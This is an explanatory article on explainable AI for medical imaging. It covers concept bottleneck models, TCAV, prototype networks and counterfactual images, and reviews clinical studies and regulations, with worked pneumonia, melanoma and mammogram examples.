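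In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that a model's opacity is a problem only insofar as it undermines two goals: ensuring that the model works on new patients, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Validation serves the first goal better than a heatmap can. In the COVID-19 study, tests on films from other hospitals showed that the networks failed there. The heatmaps then helped to find out why. A developer needs to know the reason to repair a model, but a hospital may not need to know it to reject one.

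Validation helps less with the second goal. If a model's scores are accurate, about 87 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.87 will have pneumonia, but a doctor cannot tell from the score whether a particular patient is one of the other 13. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that this is why clinicians did not consider overall accuracy sufficient. One of the Dutch clinicians raised a related problem, wondering how a doctor could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a decision that was not the doctor's own.

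A heatmap doesn't identify the 13 patients either, so the case for validation is strong against anyone who offers heatmaps as proof of safety. It is weaker against an explanation that lists the findings and the alternatives, because a doctor can check those against the patient.

### What regulators require

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. In its current guidance on this condition, issued in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation.

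Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations are. The test therefore matters mainly for tools that work with records and notes. Highlighted words alone seem unlikely to pass the test, because a clinician could see which words the model weighted but not how they led to the recommendation. Explaining the model's reasoning has not been a general requirement for approval of software that does count as a device. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that many of the AI devices on the US market used black-box models.

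Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Article 13 does not prescribe heatmaps or any other method of explanation. From 2 August 2028, it will apply to AI in medical devices that need an independent conformity assessment. The original date was 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, delayed it by a year.

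## Explanations built from named clinical findings

Unlike a heatmap, a list of findings with their probabilities gives a doctor the name of each finding. But the list explains the diagnosis only if the model used those findings to reach it. A developer could instead train a network to compute the findings and the diagnosis separately, and the doctor would see the same screen. Researchers call these findings concepts, and their methods differ mainly in how strictly they make the diagnosis depend on the concepts.

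### The concept bottleneck model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the tie into the network itself. One part of their model, $g$, turns an image $x$ into a score for each concept on a fixed list. The other part, $f$, computes the diagnosis from those scores:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Since $f$ never receives the image, the image can affect the diagnosis only through the concept scores, which form the bottleneck. Training requires images that experts have labelled with both the concepts and the diagnosis. After training, the model predicts the concepts without expert labels.

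Take a small pneumonia model with two concepts. Suppose $f$ multiplies the score for opacity (a pale area in the lung) by 2 and the score for effusion by 1, subtracts 1, and converts the sum $z$ to a probability with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a film with an opacity score of 0.9 and an effusion score of 0.2, the result is

$$\sigma(2 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.2 - 1) = \sigma(1.0) = 0.73$$

The opacity adds 1.8 to the sum and the effusion adds 0.2, so the doctor can see which finding led to the output. A doctor who recognises the pale area as a fold of skin can set the opacity score to 0 and leave the rest alone:

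$$\sigma(2 \times 0 + 1 \times 0.2 - 1) = \sigma(-0.8) = 0.31$$

Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention. The doctor can also use it to ask "what if" questions. For example, with the original opacity score and a definite effusion (a score of 1), the probability would be 0.86. The answers describe only the model, so setting the effusion score to 0 shows what probability it would return but doesn't predict whether draining the fluid would help the patient.

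Unlike attention weights, concept scores can all be low at once, and a finding with a negative weight in $f$ visibly counts against the diagnosis.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays. The model had to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In a second task, it had to identify 200 species of bird from photographs using 112 concepts such as wing colour. They trained the two parts of the model in three ways:

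- Independent: $g$ learns to predict the concepts from images, and $f$ learns to predict the diagnosis from the experts' concept labels.
- Sequential: $g$ learns in the same way, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces.
- Joint: both parts learn at once, by minimising $L_Y + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}$, where $L_Y$ is the error in the diagnosis, $L_{C_j}$ is the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

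They compared these with a standard network that does not use concepts and with a multitask network, which predicts the concepts and the diagnosis side by side. Lower numbers are better in both columns. The knee column gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5 |
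| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the bird task but not on the knee task. The knee task suits the design unusually well because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade. Accuracy might fall more for a diagnosis that depends partly on an overall impression.

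Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing the model's concept scores on the knee X-rays with the radiologists' values from the dataset. Replacing the scores for just two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist used the model, so the experiment measured how much accurate corrections reduce error but did not test whether busy doctors would make them.

They also found that corrections helped less when $f$ was a simple weighted sum, as in the pneumonia example, than when it was a small neural network. They could not explain this result, which is awkward because the weighted sum is the version a doctor can read.

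The design guarantees faithfulness only for the step from concepts to diagnosis. An ordinary network turns the image into concepts, and its opacity score could depend on the grain that mobile X-ray machines leave on their films. A doctor reading "opacity 0.9" would have no way of knowing that it did.

In one of the bird experiments, bottleneck models were partly protected against such shortcuts. Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 per cent. A concept such as black wings occurs in many species, and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background is a poorer clue to the concept than to the species. Koh and colleagues stress that the protection depends on the choice of concepts.

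### Testing a finished model for a concept

A hospital that already has a working classifier may not want to train a new one. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which tests an existing network for a concept without changing the network.

To test a pneumonia classifier for consolidation, an analyst runs a set of films that show consolidation and a set of random films through the network, and records its internal values for each film at a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using these values. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the consolidation films.

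The analyst then checks whether moving a film's internal values a little in this direction would raise the pneumonia score $h$. The sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(x) \cdot v$$

where $\nabla h(x)$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the internal values. With only two internal values, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8) give 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. This is positive, so more "consolidation" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of all pneumonia films for which $S$ is positive. If 80 films out of 100 have a positive value, it is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so a concept with a tiny effect on every film scores 1.

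Any set of images, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They accept a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

They tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They also ran the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each network relied on the object or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. When they showed heatmaps from the same networks to 50 online workers, the workers correctly identified whether the object or the caption was more important only 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

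Their medical example was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less importance at grade 1. TCAV had found a medically unsound association that a map of the retina would probably have missed, but it provides no way to correct the network. The review also relied on a single expert.

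The two methods offer quite different assurances:

| | Concept bottleneck | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Requires training a new model | Works on an existing model |
| Scope | One patient's output | All images with a given label |
| Information outside the concept list | Reaches the output only through the listed scores | Can affect the output freely |
| Correcting a concept | Changes the output | Not available |

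A TCAV score is also only as reliable as its example images. If all the consolidation films came from mobile machines, the vector could represent the grain of those films instead of consolidation, and the score could still pass the significance test. A trained network also may not represent the findings doctors care about. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the ten knee concepts from their standard network with linear classifiers of this kind, the average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

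### Melanoma features

In skin cancer research, heatmaps and other image-based explanations are still more common than named findings. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 17 papers with image-based explanations and eight with text built on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) is one of the larger tests of explanations built from named findings. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 magnified skin images with features from an agreed list, such as grey patterns, white lines or black dots at the edge. A neural network learned to detect each feature, and the system diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two melanoma features. It named the features and outlined where it had found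 them.

The rule makes the diagnosis easy to challenge. If the system lists exactly two features and the dermatologist rejects one, the remaining feature is not enough to diagnose melanoma. The system's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 81 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a network trained without the labels.

In the reader study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases: without help, with the system's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis and its features. Their average balanced accuracy was 66.2, 72.3 and 73.2 per cent, respectively. The gain from adding the features was not statistically significant, but the features raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 per cent and their trust in the system by 18 per cent.

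The features increased clinicians' trust without improving their decisions. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it in 63 per cent of cases without the features and in 67.9 per cent with them. This difference was not significant either, and the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of about 11 points. Clinicians who rarely used the magnifying technique lost the most accuracy when the features appeared, which is a concern because they might seem to need the explanation most.

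A follow-up had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with an explanation too. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, a statistically significant increase. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, the rise was smaller and not significant.

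Each dermatologist diagnosed eight melanomas and eight moles, so one image is worth 6.25 points and the average gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. Everyone also diagnosed the same images twice, in the same order. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a second look could improve a diagnosis even if the doctor doesn't remember the first. A control group that received the plain diagnosis both times would have separated the effect of the explanations from that of the second look.

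The system had also changed, and now displayed only its most confident explanation instead of every feature it detected. The new network had separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so that it could learn from images that no dermatologist had labelled with features. Koh and colleagues call this a multitask network, and changing a predicted feature in one has no effect on the diagnosis. A dermatologist who reads "melanoma" with "grey patterns" below it will naturally assume that the patterns led to the diagnosis. They did in the 2024 system, but in the follow-up the two outputs are connected only in that they come from the same network. The follow-up therefore had the better result with readers, even though there is less reason to think its explanations reflect how it reached the diagnosis.

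### Feedback during fetal ultrasound

*Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a modified concept bottleneck model that gives feedback to clinicians who scan fetuses to assess their growth. The feedback uses established clinical concepts about anatomical landmarks and image quality.

Concepts of this kind can show users what to do next, which most explanations do not. If the software reports a missing landmark, the operator can move the probe while the patient is still there. For this reason, Bashir and colleagues chose concepts that users could act on.

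Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe the evaluation as the largest prospective study of concept-based explanations in their systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*. It involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals. Clinicians judged the explanations about landmarks and image quality useful in 75 per cent of cases, and the outlines of anatomical structures useful in 72.4 per cent.

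Those figures are good for software tested in several hospitals, but they measure opinions about usefulness, not whether the explanations improved the scans or the estimates of fetal growth.

The rest of the evidence is limited. Only six of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed used concepts. In one of them, seven radiologists scored prostate MRI scans more accurately when they used interactive concept explanations. In two studies of heatmaps for prostate MRI, by contrast, radiologists rated the maps poorly or found no more lesions with them. In another study, six clinicians who were shown concept scores along with prototypes (typical image parts for comparison) became more confident in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

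### Leakage through the scores

A concept score is a number with many possible values, so it can carry more information than whether a finding is present. Researchers call it concept leakage when the diagnosis depends on this extra information.

Return to the small pneumonia model, and suppose that joint training has given effusion a weight of 5 and changed the constant to −1.8. Pneumonia was more common on films from mobile machines in the training data. The network has no concept for the type of machine, but it can reduce its errors by raising the effusion score slightly on those films. For a patient with an opacity score of 0.9 and no effusion, the results are:

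| Effusion score | Reading at a cut-off of 0.5 | Sum | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (fixed machine) | Absent | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 (mobile machine) | Absent | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 0 (set by the radiologist) | Absent | 0.0 | 0.50 |

The model is right about the effusion in every row, so checking concept accuracy would reveal no error. But the type of machine raised the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, and the list attributes the change to an effusion that isn't there. A radiologist who enters the true value of 0 also removes information that the model depends on, which may make the output worse.

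Koh and colleagues found this kind of failure in a joint model for knee X-rays with $\lambda$ set to 0.01, which gave the concepts very little weight in training. Its concept scores matched the true findings less well, and replacing them with the radiologists' values slightly increased the error. Developers can test for leakage the same way, by replacing every concept score with the correct value and checking whether the diagnoses get worse.

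One remedy is to pass only a 0 or a 1 to the final step. This makes the first two rows of the table identical to the third, but the scores can no longer reflect real uncertainty about a finding. The 2024 melanoma system similarly counts features as either present or absent. Another remedy is to train the concept part and the final step independently, so that training doesn't reward the concept part for encoding extra information in its scores. On the knee data, the independently trained model had the lowest error of the three once all ten concepts were correct, but did slightly worse than the others without corrections.

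### Missing concepts and lost accuracy

An incomplete list of concepts causes more errors when the model can't leak information. If a strict bottleneck's only concepts are opacity and effusion, it can't distinguish pneumonia from a partly collapsed lung, because both cause an opacity. It would need a concept for lost lung volume. A model that leaks might still distinguish them by encoding the missing information in another concept's score.

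Koh and colleagues discuss adding a side channel, a direct connection from the image to the diagnosis, to supply whatever the list leaves out. This can restore accuracy, but the side channel may also detect the opacity. If so, a doctor who sets the opacity score to 0 removes only part of the opacity's influence on the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues suggest restricting the side channel during training so it can't duplicate the listed concepts.

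A less risky remedy is to improve the list of concepts. In earlier work, researchers showed people pairs of examples, asked what distinguished them, and used the answers as new concepts. In medicine, a developer could show radiologists pairs of films that the model confuses. This takes experts' time, but any finding they add will be a named one that a doctor can check.

Joint training also recovers some accuracy. On the birds it closed most of the gap with the standard network, but it let the model adjust its concepts to suit the task. The follow-up melanoma system gave up the bottleneck to gain accuracy from unlabelled images. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5 per cent on its internal test images, against 83.6 per cent for a standard network, but both scored about 77 per cent on images from a separate clinic. That gain is small given that the system lost the link between the features and the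 diagnosis.

### The cost of labels, and disagreement about them

Labelling concepts takes a lot of work because someone has to record each finding on each image. Koh and colleagues point out that a doctor who already has to examine an image may need little extra time to note its findings. They also argue that the labels may partly make up for the work by reducing the number of training images needed. On the knee X-rays, the sequential bottleneck matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the training images. This did not hold for the bird images, where the standard network did better than the sequential bottleneck at every size of dataset.

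Experts also disagree about what they see. Chanda and colleagues used the Dice coefficient to compare the features that different clinicians chose for the same skin image. The coefficient is twice the number of shared features divided by the total number chosen. If one clinician picks three features and another picks two, with one in common, it is 2/5, or 0.4. The average was only 0.28 between clinicians and 0.27 between the system and clinicians. The system thus agreed with clinicians about as poorly as they agreed with each other, which is a fairer description than the strong alignment that Chanda and colleagues report.

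The usual remedy is a majority vote among several experts. For the birds, Koh and colleagues took the vote across each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. Doing this for a disease would give every melanoma the same features, and a doctor could learn nothing about an individual patient from them. A medical dataset needs several experts to label the same image, and it should also record how far they disagreed so that a doctor can tell a contested finding from a clear one.

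### Concepts without hand labels

Vision-language models can supply concepts without anyone having to label thousands of films. A developer writes a list of findings, or generates one with a language model, and the vision-language model scores how well the image matches each phrase. These scores can serve as the concept layer of a bottleneck model. RadZero, the chest X-ray model with similarity maps, produces scores of this kind.

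But each concept's name is then only the phrase the developer typed, and its score may reflect something else that tends to appear with the finding. To check this, radiologists would need to label a sample of films, including some from other hospitals, and compare their labels with the scores. Leakage is also a greater risk here, because a long list of similarity scores can carry a lot of information about the image besides the named findings.

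A sparse autoencoder begins with the model's internal values instead of a list of phrases. It is a small network that rewrites the internal values $h$ for an image as a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct $h$ from that list:

$$z = \max(0,\; Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Vz + d$$

Training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. As a result, only a few of the thousands of features are active for each film, and ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing.

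The features have no names at first. A person or a language model proposes a name for each feature after examining the films that activate it most strongly, or the reports on those films. Suppose the top 20 films for a feature all show a pacemaker. Many patients with pacemakers also have an enlarged heart, so the feature could be responding to either. A radiologist could find out which by testing the feature on new films that show one without the other.

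A correctly named feature may still have had no effect on the diagnosis. To check, the developer has to set the feature to zero, reconstruct the internal values $h$ and measure the change in the output. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the part of $h$ it misses may include information the diagnosis depends on, much as an incomplete concept list leaves out findings.

These methods also differ from the earlier ones in who is responsible for the names. Radiologists recorded the findings on the knee X-rays, and dermatologists labelled the features of the skin images one by one. When a language model proposes the names, a developer who wants to show them to doctors still needs clinicians to check them against images, which brings back some of the labelling work.

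## Explanations by comparison with other images

A radiologist can place one image beside another to explain a finding without naming it. In the CheXplain survey, doctors said that radiologists most often explain a result by comparing it with the patient's other images. Software can offer similar comparisons by displaying parts of earlier patients' images that resemble the new one, or by generating an altered version of the patient's own image that produces a different output.

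### Prototype networks

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that makes the first kind of comparison, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. The network stores ten prototypes for each species. A prototype is a vector that represents a small part of one training photograph, such as a woodpecker's head.

An ordinary convolutional network first turns a new photograph into a 7×7 grid, with a vector $z$ for each cell. For each prototype $p$, ProtoPNet then finds the most similar cell and gives it the score

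$$s = \max_z \; \log\frac{\|z-p\|^2+1}{\|z-p\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives only 0.7. The network multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each species and converts the totals to probabilities.

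In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to a stored head of that species, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a stored wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.9 points to the species' total. The user sees each matching part of the new photograph, the stored part it resembles and the points it adds. The network scores every other species the same way, so a medical version could also show how close the alternative diagnoses came.

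Training has three steps. The first moves parts of each training image towards a prototype of the correct class and away from the prototypes of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest real image part from its class, so that the picture shown to the user matches the vector used in the calculation. The third adjusts the weights, pushing those between a prototype and classes other than its own towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on arguments like "this is species A because it does not look like species B". Doctors might want such arguments, since they also need evidence against a diagnosis.

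Using prototypes sacrificed little accuracy. Depending on the underlying network, ProtoPNet scored between 3.5 points lower and 2.9 points higher than the same network without prototypes. Chen and colleagues also pointed out that ProtoPNet shows which earlier cases a region of an image resembles, whereas attention maps show only which region the network gives weight to.

### Prototypes for mammograms

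*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted ProtoPNet to masses on mammograms. Radiologists judge a mass partly by its margin, and the study included three types. A spiculated margin, with spikes radiating outwards, suggests cancer, while a circumscribed (sharply defined) margin usually indicates a benign mass. The third type, the indistinct margin, is blurred.

The ordinary ProtoPNet classified margins accurately on validation images, but it did so using parts of the mammogram that had nothing to do with the margin. A radiologist therefore marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and Barnett and colleagues added a penalty to the training:

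$$\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{same type}} \|m \odot A_p\| \; + \sum_{p\,\in\,\text{other types}} \|A_p\|$$

$A_p$ is the map of similarities between the image and prototype $p$, and $m$ is 0 where the radiologist marked the image and 1 elsewhere. A spiculated prototype is penalized for matching anything outside the marked area of a spiculated mass, or anything at all on a circumscribed one. On images without these detailed marks, $m$ is 0 over the whole lesion. The network also averages the nine best-matching cells out of 196 instead of using only the best one.

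The finished network has 11 prototypes. It computes a score for each margin type and predicts cancer from those three scores alone:

$$y = -16\,c - 10\,i + 6\,s, \qquad P(\text{cancer}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{y-155}{100}\right)$$

Here $c$, $i$ and $s$ are the circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated scores. Raising the spiculated score by 10 adds 60 to $y$ and multiplies the odds of cancer by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. This last step is a small concept bottleneck. Barnett and colleagues trained it after everything else and kept the margin scores fixed, so training it could not add hidden information about cancer to those scores.

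The study compared IAIA-BL with the original ProtoPNet and with VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on 78 test images. The last two rows of the table give the share of the most strongly highlighted area that lay inside the lesion or inside the radiologist's marks.

| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Highlighted area inside the lesion | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
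| Highlighted area inside the marks | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The network learned to focus on the lesion in new patients from detailed marks on only 30 images, a good result for so little of a radiologist's time. But the training directly rewarded what the last two rows measure, and even so, more than half of the highlighted area lay outside the marks. Barnett and colleagues also concluded that the standard network relied on tissue outside the lesion, but they based this on its Grad-CAM maps, which they acknowledge may not match what the network computed.

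IAIA-BL predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a standard network that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists. With 75 images, the margins of error overlap. Barnett and colleagues point out that doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2 per cent chance of cancer, so a prediction of 95 per cent leads to the same recommendation as one of 5 per cent. They hoped that radiologists would use the comparisons to check the model's reasoning and overrule it when necessary, but left studies with radiologists to future work.

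### Similar to the network, or similar to a doctor

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, lists the reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final step is a simple weighted sum, the sum depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The explanation also requires that images the network scores as similar look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that they may not.

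The first experiment used photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly and changed their pixel values by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a difference people could not see. In one example, the network had matched a stored bird's head to the head in the photograph. After the change, it matched the stored head to the bird's belly with an even higher similarity, and it still named the right species.

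The second experiment matters more for hospitals, because nobody is likely to tamper with an X-ray as in the first. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when images come from different sources. They then showed the network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photograph. The two looked nearly identical to a person, but in the published examples the similarity to the prototype fell sharply without the compression. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, and its display of matching bird parts did not reveal this.

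The same could happen with the grain that mobile X-ray machines leave on their films. Suppose a prototype network displays the woman's pale patch next to a patch from an earlier pneumonia patient, and both films have the grain. A doctor will see two areas of consolidation, but the high similarity may come entirely from the grain. From a comparison case, the doctor learns which earlier image the network matched, but not which shared features produced the match. A developer could test this by adding or removing grain, compression or contrast and recording how much the similarity changes.

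Hoffmann and colleagues intended their results as a call for caution. They found that adding altered images to the training made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. They also noted that a mismatch in a medical image is much harder to notice than a head matched to a belly, which anyone can spot. Clinicians may still benefit from example images. Ud Din and colleagues link them to better subjective and objective results in several studies.

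### Altering the patient's own image

A counterfactual image avoids the question of which similarity counts, because the patient's own image serves as the comparison and ideally only the relevant feature differs. To produce one, the software searches for an image $u$ that brings the classifier's output $f(u)$ close to a target $t$ while staying close to the original image $x$:

$$x' = \arg\min_u \; \big(f(u)-t\big)^2 + \lambda\, d(x,u)$$

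The first term measures how far the output is from the target. The second penalizes the distance between the two images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies the formula to the invented pneumonia film, with a target of 0 and $\lambda = 2$. Distance is the average change in brightness per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Output | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
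| Original film | 0.87 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Another patient's clear film | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Same film without the pale patch | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Same film with invisible noise | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The search correctly ranks the film without the patch above the other patient's film. But it ranks the noise above both, and a doctor would learn nothing from the noise. The search therefore also has to require that the image looks real and that the change is visible. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) points out that covering a feature with a fixed value produces implausible images. Most researchers instead use a generative model, which has learned from many real images what such images look like.

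*GANterfactual* (2022) did this for chest X-rays with generative adversarial networks. In such a network, a generator produces images while a second network, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The system has two generators, one that turns normal films into pneumonia films and one that does the reverse. Its training objective is

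$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda L_{\text{cycle}} + \mu L_{\text{identity}} + \gamma L_{\text{counter}}$$

- $L_{\text{GAN}}$ rewards the generators for images that the discriminators take for real ones.
- $L_{\text{cycle}}$ requires that a film converted to the other class and back again matches the original.
- $L_{\text{identity}}$ penalises changes to a film that already belongs to the target class.
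- $L_{\text{counter}}$ is the squared gap between the classifier's probabilities for the altered film and complete certainty in the other class.

The first three terms come from CycleGAN, an existing method for converting images, and would be the same for any classifier. Only the last term makes the result an explanation of a particular classifier. With that term, the classifier's output changed for 94.68 per cent of the altered test films, compared with 37.75 per cent for the plain CycleGAN. The plain CycleGAN had learned how the two sets of films differ, but most of its changes were not enough to change this classifier's output.

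The method produced valid counterfactuals for 99.77 per cent of normal films and 87.19 per cent of films with pneumonia, so it failed for about one pneumonia film in eight. The alterations are also larger than necessary. The researchers aimed for complete certainty instead of a result just past 50 per cent so that laypeople could see the changes.

### A test with laypeople

The same researchers compared their altered films with two kinds of heatmap. One came from LIME and highlighted the five most important image regions. The other came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a network to estimate how relevant each part was to the output. They recruited 122 participants online and gave each one type of explanation. They excluded four who had ignored the explanations or not answered seriously. Of the remaining 118, only eight had experience in health care.

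Each participant saw 12 X-rays and could move a slider to blend the original film into the heatmap or the altered film. For each X-ray, they gave their own diagnosis and then predicted the AI's. The researchers asked for both because people in a pilot study had tended to assume the AI reasoned as they did. At the end, participants described what they thought the AI focused on. Those who saw altered films understood the AI significantly better than either heatmap group did. They were also more satisfied with the explanations, trusted the AI more and felt more confident that they could detect pneumonia themselves.

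This is good evidence that laypeople find an altered image of the lung easier to understand than a coloured region. However, the prediction task may favour altered images, because a counterfactual by definition moves away from the AI's output. If the lungs look clearer in the altered film, this implies that the AI had answered "pneumonia". A participant who noticed this could predict the output without understanding the reason for it.

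The higher trust is not clearly a benefit, because the researchers chose the films so that the AI was wrong about six of the 12. Radiologists already know what pneumonia looks like, so they may gain much less than laypeople from seeing it removed from an image.

### The audit of dermatology classifiers

Developers can also use altered images to examine a classifier before patients or doctors rely on it. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They reported the audit in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, which a journal later published as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023).

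The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two image collections, one of magnified skin images and one of ordinary photographs. The generator made two versions of every original image, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which. They noted which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words, whereas a concept bottleneck would have limited them to a preset list of findings.

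For all five classifiers, the dermatologists most often noted darker pigment in the lesion. Four classifiers treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The fifth, ModelDerm, did the opposite on magnified images, which it had never been trained on. Several classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, texture and pinkness. An app called Scanoma mislabelled a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

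DeGrave and colleagues argue that heatmaps would have missed most of these features, which overlap or spread across the whole image. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the auditors, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that exposing a false link between hair and melanoma gives developers a chance to correct it.

How often the dermatologists noticed a feature only roughly indicates its influence, because the count also depends on how common the feature is, what the generator tends to change and what a dermatologist can see. The auditors discarded altered images that had visible flaws or did not change the output, so the results describe only the images that the generators handled well. Agreement with doctors was also no guide to accuracy, since Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers made more accurate predictions.

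Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar method for chest X-rays and photographs of the eye. It covers classifiers that can predict things doctors do not normally read from these images, such as a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Altered images may be especially useful for these classifiers, since no one knows in advance which finding to look for.

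### Errors in the altered image

A generator may change things that the classifier ignores. If most melanoma photographs in its training data are slightly blurred, it may add blur along with darker pigment, and a dermatologist will report both. DeGrave and colleagues modified an existing method so that training allowed only changes that moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. They also compared two generated images with each other, not with the original, so that any flaw the generator adds to every image would appear in both.

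Another check is to undo the changes one at a time. Suppose the software removes both the pale patch and the word PORTABLE from the woman's X-ray, and the developer then tests every combination:

| Pale patch | Word PORTABLE | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.87 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.21 |
| Removed | Present | 0.80 |
| Present | Removed | 0.28 |

A doctor comparing the first two films would probably notice the lung and overlook the word in the corner, even though the word caused nearly all of the change.

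This check is impossible when several features change together and no one can separate them. In the dermatology audit, the malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell from the images whether the AI was responding to skin tone, lighting or both. Either would be a concern, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

They did isolate one feature, pinkness, because ordinary software can shift an image's colours without changing anything else. When they applied such shifts to 20,260 images, making the images pinker lowered one classifier's melanoma score by up to 0.17 and raised Scanoma's, which matched what the dermatologists had seen in the generated pairs. There was no reliable way to change most other features, such as an irregular network of pigment, one at a time. *medXGAN* addresses this problem in the generator by representing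 a patient's anatomy separately from the disease. This should keep the shape of the chest fixed while an opacity disappears, but it would not necessarily separate two signs of disease that usually occur together.

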